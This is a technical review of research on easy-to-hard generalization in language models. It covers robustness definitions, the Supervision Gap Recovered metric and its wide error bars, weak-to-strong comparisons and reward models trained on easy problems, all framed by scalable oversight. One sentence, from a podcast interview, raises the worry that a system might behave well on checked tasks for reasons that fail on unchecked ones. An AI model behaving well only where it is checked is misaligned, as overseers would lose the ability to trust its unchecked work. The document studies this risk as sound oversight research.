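# Whether models that generalize from easy to hard tasks are robust, and how to test it

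## What the claim says and what robustness means

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a language model performs on hard test questions when its training or prompt contained only easy ones. In the standard example, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, ten third-grade science questions with their answers and then tested it on college questions in mathematics and the sciences. One such college question asks how long a machine with unlimited processors needs to run a short list of assignments. The model did almost as well as it did when given ten college questions instead.

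A high score on hard questions does not by itself support the natural conclusion that a model is robust and adaptable, meaning that it has a general way of solving these problems that will keep working when conditions change. That conclusion also requires specifying the kind of change the model is robust to, and having some reason to rule out less interesting explanations for the score.

Researchers give a model its easy examples in four main ways. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on new examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt before the question, as in the third-grade case, and changes no weights. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations for each candidate answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. The model's own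 weights don't change. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

### Why people want easy supervision to be enough

People can train a model properly only where they can tell right answers from wrong ones. In specialist fields, checking answers is slow, expensive and unreliable. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that PhD students and PhD holders can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong. The general problem of giving a model a good training signal when its outputs are hard to assess is called scalable oversight.

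In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), host Daniel Filan gave the example of an AI chief executive that people train on the business decisions they understand, hoping it does well on the ones they don't. In the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase distinguishes two responses to this problem. People can get better at evaluating the model's work, or they can rely on the model to "just generalize correctly". Easy-to-hard experiments measure how well the second response might work. Based on such experiments, Hase (2024) suggested in *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a post for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought.

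Experimenters need an answer key to score the hard questions, so they use questions with known answers as stand-ins for questions that nobody can mark. In real use, a supervisor who can mark only easy work has no such key and no direct way to notice that the hard work has gone wrong, and so relies heavily on the model's generalization being robust. Filan worried in the interview that a system might behave well on the tasks people check for reasons that don't apply to the tasks they don't check. Hase granted that the results could look worse for human values than for biology, because a model's early training may give it less incentive to learn human values.

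### Who draws the inference, and in what words

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) state the claim most plainly in *OMEGA*. They built a benchmark of computer-generated mathematics problems, trained models on the simpler problems from a template and tested them on more complex problems from the same template. For instance, a model might learn to count the rectangles inside an octagon and then be tested on a twelve-sided figure. They write that this comparison "probes robustness", and they ask whether the model extends the same algorithm to harder problems or has memorized solutions at one level of complexity.

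Work on puzzles often draws the same inference. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) fine-tuned a video-generating model on easy mazes only, found gains on medium and hard mazes, and concluded that the model had learned a maze-solving strategy that scales. *ViDecide* (2026) trained models on puzzles from the box-pushing game Sokoban with at most three boxes and tested them on puzzles with four or five. Across these tests and some oversized boards from a second game, models trained with the best method solved between 38% and 74% of puzzles. Based on these results and tests on new layouts, the researchers suggest that their models learn "transferable rules" and do more than mimic the training solutions.

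Other papers word the claim more carefully. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) trained models on Sudoku puzzles that can be solved with seven fixed strategies, then tested them on puzzles that need another strategy, backtracking, or both. Its model, which can fill in the blanks in any order, solved 49.88% of the hard puzzles, against 32.57% for a model that generates its answer one step at a time. The paper calls its model "more robust to this distribution shift". That wording is about right for a model that still fails half the puzzles, because it is comparative and names the shift. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained a model on Rubik's Cubes at a depth of three rotations. The model solved 58% of cubes at four rotations and 45% at five, which the paper describes as "extrapolation to unseen task complexity". Results like these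 can't support a stronger claim, so this is good wording to copy.

### A robust result and a robust model

Hase and colleagues use the word "robust" to describe their results. They report that the finding holds across several model families, sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, seven measures of hardness, four datasets and several training methods. That is a separate matter from whether any one model's answers stay the same when someone varies the questions. In the AXRP interview, Hase speaks of language models learning "robust generalizable skills", but he credits those skills to pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and not to the handful of easy examples.

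Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness in a way that makes this kind of slippage easier to catch. On their account, a claim of robustness must specify a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (which changes count) and a tolerance (how much the target may change). The target T is robust to the modifier M if setting M to any value in the domain changes T by no more than the tolerance α.

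Suppose a model trained on easy questions scores 90% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, a copy trained on hard questions scores 62% on hard ones, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. If the target is accuracy on hard questions and the modifier is the difficulty of the *training* examples, accuracy changes by 2 points, so the result is robust. If the target is the first model's accuracy and the modifier is the difficulty of the *test* questions, accuracy changes by 30 points, so the result is not robust.

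The main comparison in easy-to-hard work is of the first kind. It shows that a training procedure still works when the training data is easy. Accuracy can still fall steeply as the questions get harder, and Hase and colleagues observed this on nearly all of their hardness measures.

*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Buhmann and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current evaluations because they mostly equate robustness with ordinary generalization and measure it with accuracy scores. If robustness just means a good score on unfamiliar data, then every model that generalizes from easy to hard tasks is robust by definition, and calling it robust adds no information.

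### Five senses of the word

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes dimensions of robustness by the kind of perturbation or shift involved. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) likewise defines robustness as reliable performance under "specified changes" to the input. Five senses of robustness matter for easy-to-hard claims.

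A model is robust under distribution shift if it still performs well when its inputs come from a different source or population than its training data. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images, because the clinics had taken them in poor light.

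A model is robust under meaning-preserving change if it performs equally well when a problem is rewritten in a way that keeps the correct answer and the required method the same. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question is one such rewrite, but *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that reordering the choices on MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, can move a model by up to eight places in the rankings. Surveys often mean this kind of robustness when they use the word without qualification. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's robustness as performance that holds "regardless of question phrasing", and *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) has a similar definition for models that process sound. A related test changes the numbers in a problem,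 and therefore the answer, but not the method. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) did this to one short word problem and found that the success rates of the best models of the day varied widely between equally difficult versions.

Worst-case, or adversarial, robustness measures how well a model performs when an opponent picks the most damaging input. Freiesleben and Grote mention a colored patch that disables a self-driving car's motion-sensing system when placed in a scene. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines worst-case robustness as one minus the highest risk that any permitted attack can produce, and distinguishes it from stability under small changes. Worst-case robustness can be much lower than average accuracy. Suppose an attacker can alter a question in twenty ways, of which nineteen leave the model's error rate at 5% and one raises it to 60%.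 Average accuracy over the twenty is about 92%, but worst-case robustness, with error rate as the risk, is 40%.

A model can also be robust in the sense that it does not rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is an unintended rule that gives right answers on the data at hand but fails elsewhere. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays that owed its accuracy to incidental features, such as hooks at the edges of the images. The problem became apparent only when someone asked how the model would perform in a different clinic.

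The last sense is reliability on easy items as well as hard ones. This is less safe to assume for models than for people, because a person who can do college physics can nearly always do third-grade physics. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on easy problems alone and on hard problems alone, and performance dropped when each version was tested on the other difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which sorts questions into finer bands of difficulty, also found limited transfer between levels.

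### Which of these an easy-to-hard score can inform

An easy-to-hard test covers only one kind of distribution shift, in which the questions get harder but the rule connecting question to answer stays the same. Freiesleben and Grote class this kind of extrapolation as at most a sub-type of robustness. Distribution shift can also take other forms. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of route planning, treats longer routes and unfamiliar maps as independent axes, and *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) separates a problem's difficulty from the form in which it appears.

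The score doesn't measure robustness in the other four senses. The usual test includes each hard question once, in one wording, with no adversary present, and scores only the hard questions. A model could get 60% of them right, then get half of those wrong when they are reworded. It could have reached 60% through a shortcut that happens to work on both the easy and the hard questions. It could also get any share of the easy questions wrong without lowering its score.

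The evidence that success on difficult problems indicates robustness is poor. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) studied problems that a model solves every time in their original form. They labeled a problem "robust" if no family of rewrites lowered the model's accuracy by more than 0.10, and "spurious" if at least one family lowered it by 0.25 or more. They then estimated each problem's difficulty and measured how often a robust problem ranked as easier than a spurious one, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.88 on competition problems but 0.35 on MATH, an older collection, where the robust problems tended to be harder.

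The samples are small, with only 34 labeled competition cases. One family of rewrites, which appears more often on the easy MATH problems than on the hard ones, may account for most of the reversal. The rewrite that decides most of the competition labels inserts a contradictory premise, which changes the problem's meaning and makes the correct answer "no solution". These results don't establish a general rule in either direction, but they are enough to make inferring robustness from difficulty a bad idea.

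"Adaptable" doesn't fit either. Engineers often treat adaptability and robustness as near-opposites. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives one definition of robustness as the ability to resist change *without* adapting, and *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) reserves adaptivity for systems that receive up-to-date knowledge of their conditions and respond to it. In a standard easy-to-hard test, the model's weights stay fixed while it works through the hard questions, and it gets no feedback on its answers that it could adapt to.

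In a looser sense, "adaptable" might mean able to switch to a new approach when the old one stops working. Sun and colleagues tested this with a benchmark that includes, besides the easy-to-hard comparison, problems that require a model to combine two skills it learned separately and problems that require it to replace a familiar tactic with a different one. In the experiments that Ai2 describes, the researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each type of test. The models improved notably on harder versions of familiar problems, though the gains flattened out at the highest complexity. They improved only a little at combining skills, and hardly at all on problems where they had to change tactics. A model can therefore generalize from easy to hard problems without being adaptable in this sense.

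### Five explanations of a high score on hard questions

A model's correct answers have at least five possible explanations. Sun and colleagues offer two, a general algorithm or memorized solutions. Several explanations can be true of one model, each accounting for some of its correct answers.

1. The split between easy and hard may not separate anything. A college question can turn on recalling one common fact, and a third-grade question can need careful reasoning. Hase and colleagues found that their measures of hardness correlated only weakly with one another, so a question that is hard by one may be easy by the next. The control is to confirm that accuracy really falls from the easy set to the hard set, and to repeat the experiment with several hardness measures.

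2. Contamination may have put the test questions, or close equivalents, into the model's training data. Hase and colleagues say openly that they could not rule this out for any of their four datasets. The control is fresh items, which someone wrote or generated after the collection of the training data or has kept private since.

3. A shortcut may work at both levels. If the longest option is usually the correct one in third-grade tests and in college tests, a model that picks the longest option will carry its success from one to the other, and no quantity of easy examples will expose it. Hase remarks in the interview that incomplete supervision ought still to single out the right function, and takes some comfort from the fact that more easy data kept improving the hard scores. A shortcut that holds at both levels could produce the same rising curve. The control is conflict items, questions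 on which the suspected shortcut and the intended method give different answers.

4. The easy examples may have brought out an ability that the model already had, which is called elicitation. Hase and colleagues favor this explanation themselves and do not conclude that they taught the models entirely new skills. It is hard to see how they could have, since ten third-grade questions contain no college physics. This would be good news for anyone steering a system that is already competent, and it would say little about tasks that are new to the model. The control is to measure what the untrained model can do on the hard questions, with good prompts and many attempts, and to credit the easy examples only with what they add.

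5. The model may have learned a general method from the easy examples, as the claim of robustness supposes. The control is a task that the model demonstrably could not do beforehand, with fresh test problems at several sizes well beyond the training range. Sun and colleagues went part of the way: they set the complexity of their training problems so that the untrained model got fewer than half of them right. That leaves room for learning, but a model that already solves some of the problems may have had the method all along and applied it badly.

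## The original experiments and how their score works

Most of the evidence that easy training data is nearly as good as hard training data comes from experiments that Hase and colleagues published in 2024. They used open models from 2023, which are now far behind the best, so the accuracies are of historical interest. The design and scoring choices still matter, because anyone who runs such a test today has to make them again.

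### Four sets of questions and three ways of training

Hase and colleagues took their questions from four public datasets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from US schools, grades 3 to 8. MMLU-STEM-5 is the part of MMLU that covers mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science at high-school and college level. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8k has grade-school word problems with numerical answers and no options to choose from.

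They defined easy and hard separately for each dataset. For ARC, questions from grades 3 to 5 were easy and those from grade 8 were hard. They repeated the ARC experiment with two other ratings of the same questions, one of difficulty and one of the cognitive skill required. For MMLU, high school questions were easy and college questions were hard. StrategyQA questions were easy if they needed one or two facts and hard if they needed four or five. GSM8k problems were easy if they took two or three steps and hard if they took six to eleven.

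The main results come from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, a model from Meta. Some experiments also covered its 7- and 13-billion versions, a version tuned for chat, Qwen-72B and Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers fitted the models in three ways:

- In-context learning, with 10 solved examples in the prompt for ARC and MMLU and 8 for the other two datasets.
- A linear probe, trained on 160 questions.
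- QLoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, also on 160 questions.

Training on 160 questions is a compromise, because a fair comparison needs as many hard training questions as easy ones, and any hard question used for training can't be used for testing. MMLU-STEM-5 has only 603 college questions, so training on 160 leaves 443 for testing. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different randomly chosen training questions, to average out the effect of which questions were picked. On StrategyQA and GSM8k, they mostly had the model write out its reasoning before answering.

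### Supervision Gap Recovered

Each experiment gives three accuracies, all on the hard questions. Call them Z for the zero-shot baseline (the model with no task examples), E for the model trained on easy questions and H for the model trained on hard ones. The benefit of hard training data is H − Z, and the benefit of easy training data is E − Z. Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) is the second as a share of the first:

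SGR = (E − Z) / (H − Z)

Suppose the model scores 50% zero-shot, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training. Easy training raised the score by 8 points and hard training raised it by 10, so SGR is 8/10, or 80%. SGR is 0% if easy training doesn't change the score and 100% if it raises the score as much as hard training does. It can also be negative if easy training lowers the score, or above 100% if easy training raises the score more than hard training does.

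SGR also equals 1 − (H − E) / (H − Z). This is 100% minus the shortfall of easy training (H − E, here 2 points) as a fraction of the whole gap (H − Z). A high SGR can therefore come from a small shortfall or a large gap.

### What the experiments found

For Llama-2 70B with in-context learning, SGR was between 70% and 100% on every dataset. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points of SGR.

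| Dataset | Hardness measure | Hard questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC | Difficulty rating | 1,588 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC | Cognitive skill | 1,588 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | High school or college | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 427 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | Reasoning steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 |

Only four of the six rows are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although Hase and colleagues describe these results as significant. The other two, MMLU and StrategyQA, both have a p-value of 0.079. The StrategyQA interval runs from −21% to 165%, so easy data could be useless or much better than hard data. The p-values are also for a test of whether SGR differs from zero, meaning whether easy examples are better than none. The headline claim that easy examples are about as good as hard ones is stronger and more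 surprising, and only the ARC results support it with any precision.

The other training methods gave similar results, except that SGR looked worse on GSM8k with QLoRA. On ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, QLoRA's SGR stayed between 70% and 100%. The researchers reply that easy and hard training do equally well on GSM8k when the test includes questions of all difficulties. This is a weak defense, because the easy-trained models did better on the easy and medium questions in that test, which could offset their worse results on the hard ones.

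Model size made little difference. On MMLU, SGR was close to 100% for Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The gap in difficulty between training and test questions may matter more. When the researchers replaced the high-school examples with eighth-grade ARC questions, SGR on the same college questions was 74%, and with third-grade questions it was 57%. Moving from high school to eighth grade also changes the dataset, so difficulty may not be the only cause of that drop. Moving from eighth to third grade stays within ARC, but the 17-point drop is small compared with the margin of ±59 on the high-school figure. Still, the drop is consistent with *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which found that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows.

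Hase and colleagues also asked which data to label on a limited budget. If a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, the same budget covers twice as many easy questions, and with linear probes, training on the easy questions gave better results more often than not. Label errors can also favor easy data. Assuming that hard questions are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones, easy data gave better results on MMLU once its own error rate reached 10%. This argument for easy data doesn't depend on SGR being near 100%.

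The researchers favor elicitation as the explanation and think it works about equally well for easy and hard questions. They suggest that language models may represent internally whether a statement is true, and that a few solved examples may encourage the model to answer using that representation. If the representation is the same for third-grade and college statements, third-grade examples are enough to elicit it. This would also explain why some earlier work found different results. For example, BERT, a much smaller language model, did worse on commonsense tasks after training on easy data, but it had learned far less in pretraining, so there was less to elicit. The experiments fit this account but don't test the mechanism.

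### Why the ratio is fragile

Accuracy on a finite set of questions is an estimate, and another equally good set would give a somewhat different number. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 60% of 443 college questions right, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/443), or about 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 4.5 points.

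SGR uses differences between such scores. These differences are less noisy when the models are compared question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that the standard error of a difference between two models on the same questions is about the same as that of a single score. So in the worked example, the 10-point gap between zero-shot and hard training is really somewhere between 5.5 and 14.5 points, and the 8-point gain from easy training is between 3.5 and 12.5.

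Dividing one uncertain number by another makes matters worse. If all three differences among Z, E and H have the same standard error s, the standard approximation for the error of a ratio gives

SE(SGR) ≈ s / (H − Z) × √(1 − SGR + SGR²)

With s = 2.3, a gap of 10 points and an SGR of 0.8, this comes to 0.21, so the result of the worked example is 80% plus or minus about 41 points. If the gap were 3 points and the SGR still 0.8, the margin would be about ±138 points. The approximation would also be unreliable, because the true value of such a small denominator could easily be zero. Hase and colleagues instead calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling both the test questions and the five runs, and got the similarly wide margins in the table.

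More questions would narrow the margin on a difference, but getting it to ±2 points takes about 2,300 hard questions at 60% accuracy, nearly four times what MMLU-STEM-5 has. For tasks where the model writes out its reasoning and may answer differently each time, averaging several answers to each question is often easier than adding questions. In one of Miller's examples, where questions are spread evenly from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right, averaging four answers halves the variance. Averaging can't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

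Even a precise SGR doesn't measure the size of the benefit. On ARC as a whole, Llama-2 70B scored 85.9% zero-shot and 91.8% with ten randomly chosen examples. Recovering nearly all of a gap like that adds less than 6 points to what the model could already do without examples. A reader who sees an SGR of 96% may well think that easy training produced most of the model's ability on hard questions.

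SGR also depends heavily on how well the experimenter prompts the untrained model. In the worked example, if a better prompt raises the zero-shot score from 50% to 56%, SGR drops from 80% to 2/4, or 50%, although neither trained model has changed. If a clumsy prompt instead lowers the zero-shot score to 20%, SGR rises to 38/40, or 95%. A weak baseline pushes SGR towards 100% as long as both kinds of training compensate for the prompt's flaws.

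This matters most for GSM8k. Llama-2 70B scored 4.8% on it zero-shot and 56.2% with eight worked examples, again on questions of all difficulties. Eight examples probably didn't teach the model arithmetic, and some of the jump may come from showing it how to lay out a solution. Hase and colleagues used trivially simple questions in the prompt to check whether the format of the examples could explain their results, but only on MMLU and StrategyQA. They concluded that it could not.

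### What to report beside it

The most useful numbers are the three accuracies themselves, with the number of hard questions and a standard error for each. Miller recommends putting the standard error in parentheses and adding the question-by-question differences with their intervals. The worked example would then read as follows:

| Quantity, on 443 hard questions | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50% (2.4) |
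| Easy-trained | 58% (2.3) |
| Hard-trained | 60% (2.3) |
| Hard-trained minus zero-shot | 10 points, 95% interval 5.5 to 14.5 |
| Easy-trained minus zero-shot | 8 points, 95% interval 3.5 to 12.5 |
| Hard-trained minus easy-trained | 2 points, 95% interval −2.5 to 6.5 |
| SGR | 80%, 95% interval roughly 39% to 121% |

The relevant row is the difference between hard and easy training. To say that easy data is "almost as good", an experimenter should fix a tolerance beforehand and check that the whole interval lies within it. With a tolerance of 5 points, this experiment doesn't support the claim, because hard data might be 6.5 points better. It doesn't show that easy data is worse either, and a larger test is needed to narrow the interval.

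If the interval for hard-trained minus zero-shot includes zero, it is better to leave SGR out. The report should also give the full zero-shot prompt and the number of training runs in each average. None of this is much work. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free software library that calculates paired differences and intervals from a table of results per question. When the library was applied to a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

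### The different baseline in weak-to-strong generalization

SGR is easy to confuse with a similar score from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which trained strong models on labels from weaker models. The weaker models label questions of every difficulty and get some wrong, whereas the supervisor in an easy-to-hard experiment labels only easy questions and is assumed to get them right. Both set-ups stand in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

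Their score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

where the student is the strong model trained on weak labels and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct ones. The baseline is the score of the *supervisor*. In SGR the baseline is the score of the strong model itself before any training, and the two can give opposite verdicts. Say the weak supervisor scores 40%, the strong model scores 50% zero-shot and 48% after training, and the ceiling is 60%. PGR is 8/20, or 40%, which looks like a partial success. Measured against the model's own zero-shot score, the result is −2/10, or −20%, because training did harm.

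This happened in Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, where the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model zero-shot. Hase and colleagues chose their baseline because a strong model with no supervision can be far better than a weak model with plenty. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Because the baselines differ, that figure can't be compared with an SGR of 50%.

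PGR has the same problem with small denominators. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the experiments with open models, it excluded four of 25 datasets from its further results because the supervisor, student and ceiling all performed almost perfectly on them, leaving little or no gap to recover.

Burns and colleagues also ran a true easy-to-hard experiment, the clearest early counterexample to the results of Hase and colleagues. Chess puzzles on the website Lichess have ratings that reflect how often people solve them. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. They used 50,000 training puzzles in most cases, while Hase and colleagues used 160 questions or fewer in their main comparisons. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hard puzzles they did about as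 well as they had zero-shot, or slightly worse, so SGR would be around zero or below. The gains often extended somewhat beyond the training range, to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, before disappearing at harder levels.

### Training an evaluator on easy problems

In all these experiments, the model that learns from easy examples also has to answer the hard questions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* instead divides the work between two models. A generator writes many solutions to a hard problem, and an evaluator, also called a reward model, scores them. People supply solutions and judgments only for easy problems.

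The experiments used MATH, a collection of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Levels 1 to 3 counted as easy, and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The generators and evaluators were versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The researchers trained some evaluators to predict whether each step of a solution is correct, some to predict whether the final answer is correct, and some to do both.

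The simplest use of an evaluator is to choose among the answers a generator produces. Majority voting picks the most common answer, while weighted voting counts each solution in proportion to its evaluator score. One level-5 problem says that a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and asks for the length of a hallway it crosses in 90 seconds. The correct answer is 10 meters. The generator confused hours with seconds and answered 36 meters in 139 solutions, and answered 10 meters in only 99. The evaluator gave the 36-meter solutions low scores, so weighted voting chose 10 meters, with a total of 23.7 against 11.3 for 36 meters.

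Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on harder problems. The best 34-billion-parameter system chose among 1,024 solutions per problem and got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right. With majority voting over 256 solutions, generators of that size trained on easy problems scored 46.0% or 43.4%, depending on the training data. The method carried over to programming to some extent. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of interview-level problems when it wrote a single program, and 10.7% when an evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose among 16 programs. It also solved 3 out of 100 competition-level problems this way, up from 1.

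The researchers also used the evaluator's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, with hard problems included in training. Their best 7-billion-parameter model got 34.0% of the whole test right, against 33.0% for the best earlier model, which had trained on all levels. This is the paper's most quoted kind of result, but splitting it by difficulty changes how it looks. The published percentages imply that the test had 238 easy and 262 hard problems, so they convert into counts:

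| 7-billion-parameter model | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on first easy set | 67 | 32 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 108 | 39 |
| Fine-tuned on second easy set | 105 | 39 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 128 | 42 |

Of the 48 extra problems that the first model solved after reinforcement learning, 41 were easy. For the second model, 23 of 26 were easy. On hard problems, the first model solved 7 more, raising its score from 12.2% to 14.9%, and the second solved 3 more, raising its score from 14.9% to 16.0%. The standard error of a 15% score on 262 problems is about 2.2 points, so either gain could be noise. With another algorithm, training only on easy problems produced the same scores as the second model's, but when hard problems were added to the training, the score on hard problems fell to 10.7%. The results from picking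 among solutions are better evidence for the evaluator than the reinforcement learning results are.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* doesn't report SGR or PGR, because easy-trained models sometimes beat models trained on every level. On the hard problems, a generator fine-tuned on easy data scored 12.2% and one fine-tuned on all the data scored 9.9%. With the second collection of training data, the scores were 14.9% and 13.7%. SGR and PGR both divide by the gap between a baseline and a ceiling, but here the supposed ceiling was lower than the easy-trained model's score.

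The experiments start from the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one, so an evaluator might transfer to hard problems even when a generator doesn't. Solutions to hard problems are often longer, but many of their steps could appear in solutions to easy ones. A generator that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 3 steps without error 86% of the time, but 12 steps only 54% of the time. An evaluator can look at each step separately, and it can misjudge some solutions as long as correct ones generally score higher. Even the evaluators trained only on final answers agreed more with the step-by-step evaluators than with the final answers themselves, which suggests that they too had learned to recognize sound steps.

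The argument works less well when a problem is hard because of one unfamiliar idea rather than its length. Any evaluator is also limited to choosing from the solutions the generator has written. For many level-5 problems, the generator never produced a correct solution, however many attempts the researchers tried. Re-ranking therefore succeeds only on problems the generator could already solve some of the time.

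Later results on evaluators are mixed. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework* — 

a 2025 paper on process-supervised reward models — trained a small evaluator on MATH alone and found that it beat a comparable open evaluator on two sets of olympiad-level problems, although it was slightly behind on average. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter evaluator that had learned from human judgments of steps in MATH solutions. Its combined score was 68.2 on grade-school problems and 62.6 on MATH, but 50.7 and 44.3 on the two olympiad-level sets. Most of the decline was in finding mistakes. Between the easiest and the hardest set, the share of flawed solutions in which it located the error fell from 53.1% to 29.8%, while the share of correct solutions that it accepted fell only from 95.3% to 86.1%. An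 evaluator like this becomes more lenient as problems get harder, which is a serious weakness in a substitute for people who can't check the hard work themselves.

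## Deciding what counts as easy and hard

Every result so far depends on how the researchers sorted questions into easy and hard, and several disputes about whether training on easy data is enough are partly about that sorting.

### Measures based on people and on models

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | The level at which students meet the question | One grade mixes simple recall with real reasoning |
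| Expert rating | An expert's judgment, usually on a short scale | Subjective, with few levels |
| Number of steps | Steps in a solution written by a person | Ignores how hard each step is |
| Length | Words in the question or characters in the answer | Long questions can be easy |
| Model loss | How little probability models give to the correct answer | Depends on the models and their training |
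| Pass rate | Share of a model's attempts that succeed | Depends on the model, prompt and length limit |
| IRT difficulty | An estimate from many models' right and wrong answers | Needs a large table of results |

Hase and colleagues used all of these except the last two, along with a rating of the cognitive skill required. Length and loss have no natural cutoff, so they called the lowest 30% of questions easy and the highest 30% hard. To measure loss, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of data and averaged the probability the models assigned to the right answer. These small models represent people who can't label the hard questions a stronger model will be given.

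The right measure of difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. If the worry is that people can't check hard work, hard should mean hard for people to label correctly, which is how Hase and colleagues define it. A question that people can grade easily is no problem for supervision, even if every model fails it. A test of whether training took a model beyond its previous ability should instead use questions that were hard for that model.

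Pass rates are the simplest model-based measure, but they can mislead. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tight limit on output length cuts off long solutions and makes problems look harder than they are, so it allows 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Chance can also make problems look harder. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If an experimenter labels such problems hard because of those eight failures and takes the baseline on them to be zero, the model will seem to improve on its next attempts without any training. The baseline has to come from separate attempts, not the ones used to sort the problems.

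### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, question i has a difficulty βᵢ and test-taker j has an ability θⱼ on the same scale. The probability that j answers i correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

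A language model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on its ability minus the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on one of difficulty 1, and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3.

Estimating question difficulty and model ability together helps most when different models have answered different questions. A question that strong models fail half the time is harder than one that weak models fail half the time, but raw failure rates don't show the difference. When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of models that got them wrong, so an experimenter who only wants to sort questions into bins doesn't need IRT software.

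The Rasch model does not account for guessing, although a model that guesses at random gets a four-option question right about a quarter of the time. More elaborate versions add parameters for guessing, for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and for the best score any model can reach. These versions can produce odd results because several combinations of parameters can explain the same failures. In one trial, the most elaborate version put questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale.

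### Ten levels of difficulty

That trial was part of *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which Yeganeh Kordi and four colleagues released in November 2025 and published in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. It is the most detailed study of transfer between difficulty levels. (Its printed formula for the Rasch model attaches the difficulty to the model and not to the question, which is a slip in the subscript.)

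Kordi and colleagues collected the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They fitted a Rasch model to each benchmark and used its difficulty estimates to divide the questions into ten equal bins, from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest). They then fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models' developers had already trained all seven to follow requests and answer questions (instruction tuning).

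The last column below gives the 95% margin on a model's accuracy in a single bin if it gets half the questions right.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Questions per bin | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 | ±9 |
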